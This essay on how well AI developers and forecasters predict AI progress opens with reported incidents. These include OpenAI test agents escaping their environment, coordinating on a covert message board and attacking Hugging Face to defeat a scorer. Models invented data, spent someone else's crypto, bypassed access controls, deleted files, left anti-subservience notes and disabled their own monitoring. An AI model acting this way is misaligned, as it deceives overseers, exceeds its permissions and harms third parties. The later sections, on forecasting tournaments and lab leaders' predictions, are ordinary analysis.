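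Mythos Preview also surprised Anthropic in smaller ways. It was the company's best-aligned model yet by nearly every measure Anthropic had, but early versions occasionally took reckless actions that their instructions clearly disallowed. Anthropic found some problems in its safety processes only after staff had used the model. Late in the evaluation, the company discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do, and it was not confident that it had found them all.

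### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its newest models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult security problems, without the safeguards it applies to public models. OpenAI expected the agents to work on their problems separately and to stay inside an isolated environment, which it had tested beforehand.

Earlier tests had given a fair idea of what the two models involved could do. The AI Security Institute had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two, could increasingly sustain long operations with many steps. The other, an internal research model never meant for release, did most of the damage. The problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible.

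The agents rarely gave up on these problems. They improvised a message board on a shared internal service, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
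| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service, and the security team starts repairs |
| 8 July | With tests running again, agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that someone has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
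| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its responsibility |

Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion into their systems before OpenAI knew that its models were behind it. The alert at OpenAI concerned an unusual use of credentials. OpenAI also had monitors that check what models write as they reason, but it had not been running them on this test. It later estimated that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

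Some people at OpenAI were less surprised than others. A team had seen two of the main warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. As with GPT-4o, some staff had noticed a problem and the decision-makers did not act on it, which shows that an organisation can have the information for a good forecast without anyone in charge having made one.

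OpenAI also had relevant data that nobody had looked at. When researchers later reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the internal model, they found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more frequent as training went on. Attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had also increased, and training had rewarded some of them. Nobody could have predicted from these trends that the agents would attack Hugging Face in particular, but the trends were good reasons to expect trouble.

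OpenAI's understanding of the attack changed as it investigated. Its first statement, OpenAI (2026), described models so focused on the test that they broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions. METR and Redwood Research, which studied the incident at OpenAI's request, found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents spent most of their effort trying to make the answers pass as legitimately obtained when the automatic scorer checked them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

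According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face, where people had assumed one or two.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the internal model and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Altman said it was "a good time to slow down," according to the newsletter thezvi. Fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence, The Next Web reports. The surprise also led Anthropic, a competitor, to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity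 tests.

OpenAI was surprised mainly by how the models behaved, although it also learned that abilities it had seen in controlled tests worked against real companies. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is somewhat reassuring for people who use the public product, but it also means that testing that product would have given almost no warning of what the same models did in the laboratory.

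### OpenAI's other published cases

After the attack, OpenAI began publishing cases of misbehaviour on a dedicated page, which listed 19 by mid-October 2026. In one case, during the training of a version of GPT-6 Astra, a model left notes telling its future self to "feel no obligation to be subservient." Forlini reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) that OpenAI found 27 such notes. In another case, a model could not find the earnings figures a user had asked for, so it invented them.

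Most of these cases date from May or June, and OpenAI often discovered them much later. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) covers four from June, three of which the company discovered only in August or September. In one, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet during a test and spent money from it. Its written reasoning raised the question of permission, then described the funds as "effectively abandoned." In another, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The automatic grader marked some of the resulting answers correct, which can encourage the same behaviour in later models.

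In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring. It did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Because of the delays, some of OpenAI's forecasts were based on incomplete records. Anyone at the company who estimated in July how often its models misbehaved would have missed at least three of the cases from June.

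### Models that disappointed

Developers have also expected too much. In late 2024 news organisations reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was behind schedule and had improved less than staff had hoped. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Altman warned that it was giant and expensive and would not set benchmark records. Less than two months later the company told software developers that it would withdraw the model from its API, because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many tasks.

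Pretraining for GPT-4.5 may have gone roughly as OpenAI forecast. Staff who trained the model said publicly that it had met their original goal of a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, by which they meant the effective computing power behind it. It may still have been worth less than people expected because, by then, reasoning models were doing better on hard problems at a lower price. OpenAI may have misjudged that competition.

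GPT-5 disappointed many people when it came out in August 2025, but it is a weaker example of a failed forecast. Altman had raised expectations by comparing it to an expert with a PhD. On launch day, the system that chooses which version of the model answers each question broke down, which he said made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. METR measured the length of tasks GPT-5 could complete and found it close to the existing trend. OpenAI's clearest mistake was misjudging how customers would react to losing GPT-4o. It removed the model from ChatGPT at the launch, users protested, and it quickly restored the model for those who paid. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities.

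Meta announced a very large model called Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still in training. The following month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release because staff doubted the model was enough of an improvement. People outside Meta knew about the problem only because the company had announced the model early and staff had talked to a journalist. If a developer drops a weak model without announcing it, there is no public record that the developer expected more.

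Staff can overestimate a model even while they are using it. In the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic reported several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Anthropic notes that it checked only the positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

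### What case reports leave out

These cases don't show how often developers' predictions fail. Three bad surprises in 20 major releases would make developers poor forecasters, but three in 300 would be a decent record. Nobody has published a list of all the releases, internal models and large tests that went as expected. A rare partial count exists for GPT-4o, because OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year and withdrew one. Five is a tiny sample, and an update can surprise its developer without being bad enough to withdraw.

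Accurate predictions also attract little attention. OpenAI's December 2025 warning about cybersecurity was accurate, but few people would think to include it in a collection of cases. Even a harmful failure may have been predicted. According to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), several software developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files without permission, a kind of risk that OpenAI had warned about. The OECD's summary is AI-generated and therefore weak evidence, but if it is accurate, OpenAI failed more at preventing the deletions than at predicting them.

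Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI's disclosure scheme is voluntary, and the company has called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". In September 2026, outsiders revealed that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board, which the company had not yet mentioned. OpenAI explained that it had considered the case similar to others it had already shared, according to a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That may be an honest judgement, but outsiders can't count how often a type of incident happens if similar cases are left out.

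METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts are a poor measure of how often each company's models misbehave, because Anthropic had looked hard for incidents and published a lot. Thirteen of the incidents involve Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered its best-aligned model when it wrote about them. Similarly, OpenAI's cases may cluster in May and June partly because its investigators went back over those months after the attack on Hugging Face.

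Hindsight affects the cases too. In all three main cases, the account of what the developer expected is its own, written after it knew the result. OpenAI may sincerely remember expecting a subtle update to GPT-4o, but it did not publish a probability beforehand that the update would go wrong, so nobody can work out how far off its expectations were.

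## Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys on AI capability

Organisers of forecasting tournaments collect probabilities in advance, fix the rules for deciding each answer, and score everyone once the answers are known, so hindsight can't distort the record. Most participants have been outsiders, but some studies also include people who work in the industry or follow it closely, which gives some idea of whether being closer to the labs improves forecasts.

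### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98² = 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| 10% | 0.90² = 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

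Forecasters do best by giving the probability they really believe. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when p equals q. Exaggerating or hedging therefore makes the score worse on average.

One terrible score is weak evidence against a forecaster. Someone who gives 2% to each of 50 events, one of which happens, is perfectly calibrated. Their Brier score (lower is better) is 0.96 on the event that happens but averages about 0.02 overall. Someone who said 10% every time would average 0.026. For scale, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments) averaged 0.081 on the ongoing contest ForecastBench in October 2025, against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached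 parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems have probably caught up since.

The Brier score does not distinguish well between small probabilities. Someone who gave 10% to an event that happened thought it five times as likely as someone who gave 2%, yet their scores are 0.81 and 0.96. If the event is an AI system gaining a dangerous ability, that difference in probability could determine whether anybody prepares for it.

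### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute published the scores that September.

Both groups badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

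| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

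On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' probability has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' has 0.84. The experts' score is only slightly better, even though they thought the result almost four times as likely.

Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate. The experts' edge on AI may come partly from a general optimism about technology, because they also expected more than superforecasters did from green energy, and there they were further off. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the real price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts on hydrogen are mostly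 not experts on AI, so this doesn't prove that the AI experts were merely optimistic. But four AI results are too few to prove that they were knowledgeable, especially since the results aren't independent. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to miss all four.

The participants did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored at about the tournament's 3rd percentile. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

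However skilled they were, the participants were at a disadvantage because GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, in the middle of the tournament, and the public didn't see it until the following March. An OpenAI employee with access to the model could have improved on the tournament's MMLU forecast by running the test.

The participants were also willing to spend a summer debating catastrophic risks, which makes them unusual even among experts. Only the short-term questions have been resolved so far. Accuracy on those had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risk of disaster by 2100, so the tournament gives little help in deciding whose long-term fears to trust. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave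 it 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025 by people who follow AI closely

The AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Most of the forecasters came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

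The survey's respondents were people enthusiastic or worried about AI, and they predicted benchmark results well. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so two of the starting scores rose sharply partway through.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
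| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high by about as much as Apollo Research's forecast. The Cybench forecast was clearly off, at 20 points too low. Some forecasters had ignored the trend and judged by how hard the problems sounded. Others wrongly thought labs would hesitate to publish high hacking scores because these would invite scrutiny, so their forecasts reflected guesses about companies' incentives as well as about models.

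The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect largely because some forecasts came after OpenAI announced o3's test result. The median was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. The same sort of people made both sets of forecasts with the same methods, so the shift came from the announcement. OpenAI's staff had known the result before it was announced.

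People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 gave bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest and scored slightly worse on average, though the difference could easily be chance. Some experienced forecasters did very well, including Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and came third.

### Are benchmarks easier to predict than effects?

The same 421 people were much less accurate about revenue, danger and public opinion. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales multiplied up to a year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. But many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it grew almost fivefold from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion. Tripling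 that figure gives only $19.2 billion.

By contrast, the forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%. Some forecasters had expected job losses and safety fears to push it above 5%.

To measure danger, the organisers used the risk levels in OpenAI's safety policy. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity from low to medium, and 65% for the same change for models' ability to act autonomously. Both happened, giving respectable Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.12. Forecasters gave only a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which also happened, giving a score of 0.49. Many had reasoned, apparently correctly, that a model would struggle to invent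 a truly new threat. But a model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training, and forecasters underestimated that possibility.

Specialists made the same mistake. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (July 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and superforecasters when a model would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by the time the study came out. The experts' knowledge of biology evidently didn't make up for not having tried the newest model. According to Epoch AI, both groups drastically underestimated how much models could help.

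Epoch AI concludes that the survey's forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on real-world effects, partly because they had less good data on effects to extrapolate. That is plausible, but the contrast is smaller than the table suggests, because benchmark scores stop at 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can be. On Cybench, the forecast was that models would still fail 38% of the problems, and they failed 18%. Measured by failures, the forecast was off by a factor of 2.1, slightly worse than the factor of 1.9 for revenue.

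Forecasters' confidence supports Epoch AI's view somewhat better. Some forecasters gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, compared with 58% for revenue. These figures don't properly measure calibration, because everyone was forecasting the same few events and tended to be right or wrong together. Also, fewer than half of those who answered each question gave a usable range.

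How accurate forecasters appear depends heavily on which questions they are asked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large impact on economic growth or employment by now. Such effects are easy to predict while little is happening, because a forecast of "no change" scores well until the year something changes. The AI Digest's questions leaned towards benchmarks for AI research because its organisers worry about AI automating that research.

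### Industry staff, academics, superforecasters and the public

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a more systematic exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its launch paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys over three years, meant to record what different groups believe about AI and why. The panel has more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The organisers invited experts for their standing in their fields, so LEAP doesn't rely on newsletter readers as the AI Digest did, though experts still choose whether to accept.

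LEAP offers the most direct comparison between people in the industry and everyone else. Its experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry professionals. Over the first three surveys, the organisers compared every pair of groups on each question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. They found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. The groups therefore hardly differed. Industry staff did not predict noticeably more progress than professors, nor did computer scientists compared with economists.

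Industry professionals in LEAP forecast much like academics, which is surprising if working in the industry gives people a better view of what is coming. But this doesn't show what a lab's research leads would say if they could speak freely. Only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia makes chips rather than leading chatbots. Some of the 20 may never have used an unreleased model. Those who had may have felt bound to answer from public information, and the people with the most sensitive knowledge had good reason to turn the invitation down.

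The differences between experts and the other two groups were larger. The public expected less progress than experts did in 71% of forecasts for 2030. For example, 6% of the public expected models to master FrontierMath by the end of 2030, compared with 23% of experts. Superforecasters agreed with experts in 69% of forecasts. Where they disagreed, superforecasters were usually more cautious, as they were in 2022.

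Early results suggest that the groups could agree and still be wrong. In late 2025, LEAP asked participants to predict the best score models would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast.

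This result is less dramatic than it sounds, as a reader pointed out. The set had 15 problems, so 33% means five problems and 14% means about two. Earlier models had solved one each, but not always the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved two more that no model had solved before. A difference of three programming problems can make a forecaster look five years out of date, which is a good reason not to judge anyone on one small benchmark.

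One of LEAP's best-known results also needs careful reading. The organisers first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. But they had asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose that scenario as the best match for reality. The answer is a predicted vote share, which can't be converted into a probability without more information. Someone who is 99% sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who is barely more than half sure of it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* (2025), a forum post, identified the problem, and the institute changed its wording within weeks.

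### Forecasts of AI in mathematics

Every group of forecasters made its largest errors on mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences forecast when AI would reach various milestones. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000, and one had been solved by 2025, without AI.

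In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems (*Wave 2*, 2025). The experts' median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the other groups gave similar answers. Experts' forecasts for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

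AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In November, AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. Both results came within 15 months of the survey, in which experts had thought even one by 2030 was unlikely.

Their explanations show where the reasoning went wrong. Those who gave low probabilities argued that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career and requires new concepts. Several thought that current kinds of model could never produce such concepts. They also cited the base rate of one solution in 25 years, which was sensible but assumed no change in who or what would be working on the problems. Those who gave high probabilities stressed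 that mathematics is well suited to training because proofs can be checked, and that scores on hard problems were rising fast.

They also cited an insider, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within 18 months. In June 2025 the president of the Clay institute said AI was "very far away" from having anything serious to say about the problems. The optimists who trusted the insider did better, although the Navier–Stokes solution came from OpenAI rather than Google DeepMind.

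The scores for LEAP's forecasts depend on whether the question requires a solution or a prize. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and some panellists gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 mainly for that reason. If a solution is enough, the median forecast of 10% by 2027 gets a very poor Brier score of 0.81. If a prize is required, it will probably get an excellent 0.01, since the earliest possible award is in late 2028. Both problems have time to clear the waiting period by 2030, so the 20% forecast for that date is harder to excuse.

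Todd, who sits on the panel, gave the 2027 question 7% and calls his answer "woefully off". He had expected a bigger gap between models' ability to answer hard questions with known answers and their ability to find new ideas. He also underestimated progress on the benchmarks themselves. In August 2025 he forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, which was more than most panellists expected. They reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

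The AI Digest's newsletter readers had forecast that 40% almost exactly, about eight months before most of LEAP's distinguished panel gave forecasts that were too low. Following AI news closely seems to have helped more on this question than professional standing. But this is only one benchmark, and optimistic forecasters will look accurate in any year when progress is fast.

### The revisions of 2026

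Forecasters have raised their expectations of AI. In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated one of its first questions, which asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25.

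The superforecasters had been more cautious than the experts, but they revised their forecasts more and came to predict faster progress than the experts on some questions. LEAP asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037.

Even in their revised forecasts, experts expected the length of task that models could complete with 80% success, as measured by METR, to reach only 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

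The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved much further. They come from a handful of authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and the project publishes them often enough for others to check.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Measured progress in 2025 at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, later revised to about 75% |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a lab's software engineers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
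| August 2026 | Forecasts get only slightly shorter |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect AI better than the best human AI researchers during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |

The first row comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), and the April change comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better modelling had made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the biggest revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

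Their main reason was that METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, had estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

They deserve credit for publishing that number, but it also weakens the new forecast. One of their methods kept only the old model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, then checked when those futures produced a superhuman researcher. The median was February 2027. This method relies on the far tail of a model that the evidence had just contradicted, and they had no firm explanation of what was wrong with it. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, which are more believable partly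 because they depend less on the model. METR's estimate was also rough, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

In the same month, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). This change adds less support than an independent forecast would, because both groups were reacting to much the same news about AI speeding up research.

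Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that a forecaster is underreacting to new evidence. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance today but expects to say 40% next month should say 40% now. Upward and downward revisions to a good forecast should balance out on average. The AI Futures Project had previously moved its dates later as well as earlier, so its record isn't a simple case of underreaction. LEAP's record looks more like underreaction, at least on benchmarks. Todd offers a reason based on his own mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

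Even the boldest forecasts have underestimated AI companies' revenue. *AI 2027*, which expected faster progress than occurred on most measures of capability, projected that the leading company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

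In Todd's overall ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd has a stake in this result, since critics had accused his earlier article of repeating executives' hype. He also scored a period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress will look well informed. The same habit leads to overestimates when progress is slow, as it did with green hydrogen.

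There is better evidence that inside information has improved forecasts than that working in the industry has. Forecasts for FrontierMath became more accurate after OpenAI released one test result, while LEAP's industry staff made much the same predictions as its professors. Private data from Anthropic has now led the AI Futures Project to make its boldest forecast. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, and no one has deliberately slowed development, that data will have made the forecast less accurate.

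## Lab leaders' public forecasts compared with outcomes

AI lab leaders have inside information that most tournament forecasters lack. But they usually make their forecasts in interviews and essays, where nobody defines in advance what would count as being right, so whether a forecast was correct can depend on how one interprets a few words.

### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

On 10 March 2025, the host of a Council on Foreign Relations event asked Dario Amodei how AI would affect jobs. Amodei expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said it might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said programmers would still have to decide what the software should do and whether its design was secure.

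The first forecast's deadline was therefore 10 September 2025 at the latest, and the second's was in March 2026. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience, but he was answering a question about employment in general. Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of "all the code produced", and a picture caption in the same article used "will" for the second forecast, where he had said "may".

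On that reading, the first forecast failed. At the six-month mark, a column in The Information quoted Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the AI startup Julius AI. He could believe AI was drafting 90% of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see, but thought the share was much lower for the code behind it. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) put AI's share of code at about 20–40% in most businesses other than Anthropic.

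AI's share of the world's code has probably risen a lot since then. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was on course for 14 billion a year, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. If people were still making a billion a year without AI, AI would account for the other 13 billion, or 93%. This estimate is crude because some of the 2025 commits were already AI's work, a commit can be a single line, and many of the new ones may belong to projects that nobody will use. Still, Amodei's forecast may now be close to true of the world's code by volume, about a year late.

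The forecast is easier to check for Anthropic's own code. In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim that month, relying partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff, and found that the answer depended on what counts as writing code.

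| Code counted | AI's estimated share at Anthropic, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Merged code on a minority of teams | around 90% |
| Merged code across the company | about 50% |
| All useful code, including scripts run only once | probably closer to 90% than to 50% |

Merged code is code that programmers have added to the shared codebase, where colleagues may use it or the company may put it into a product. Redwood Research thought most people would take the forecast to be about merged code, and judged that the forecast had not come true. That seems right, because someone who asks how much of a company's code AI writes is mainly asking about the code the company keeps.

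Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more had included scripts and experimental code. It also calls the 80% figure conservative, because some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) cites the company's amended share prospectus as stating that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026.

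If "contributions" means roughly the same as merged lines, Amodei's forecast came true for Anthropic 14 to 18 months after he made it. He had allowed six months at most, so the error was large for such a short forecast. But Claude was writing only a few percent of the merged code when he made the forecast, and anyone who expected people to keep writing most of it for years was further off. Redwood Research had guessed that it would take 9 to 15 months in all, which was about right or slightly too short.

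The second forecast is harder to judge, because Amodei said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code by March 2026. By then, AI was writing essentially all of some engineers' code. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had not written any code himself for more than two months. Across Anthropic, people or other tools were still producing up to a fifth of merged code in May.

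Even at 90%, AI's share of the code is a poor guide to how much faster people work. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest on design, review and meetings. If AI instantly writes 90% of the code, the same work takes

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.64

of the time, so the engineer is about 1.6 times as fast. Redwood Research guessed that the gain would be less than twofold. Anthropic's research staff thought it was larger. In a poll of 130 of them in March 2026, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI, though the company believes the true gain was somewhat lower.

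Counting lines of code gives much bigger numbers. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the third quarter, the company reported more than 45 times as much per engineer, but this figure is an average, which a few people running large numbers of agents could raise. It seems very unlikely that engineers did over five times as much useful work in the third quarter as in the second.

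### Seven other forecasts

Other leaders have made forecasts that outsiders can check, at least roughly.

| Forecast | By the deadline | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year", within two years | Not met | Ahead of people in some fields, including parts of mathematics, but not in all |
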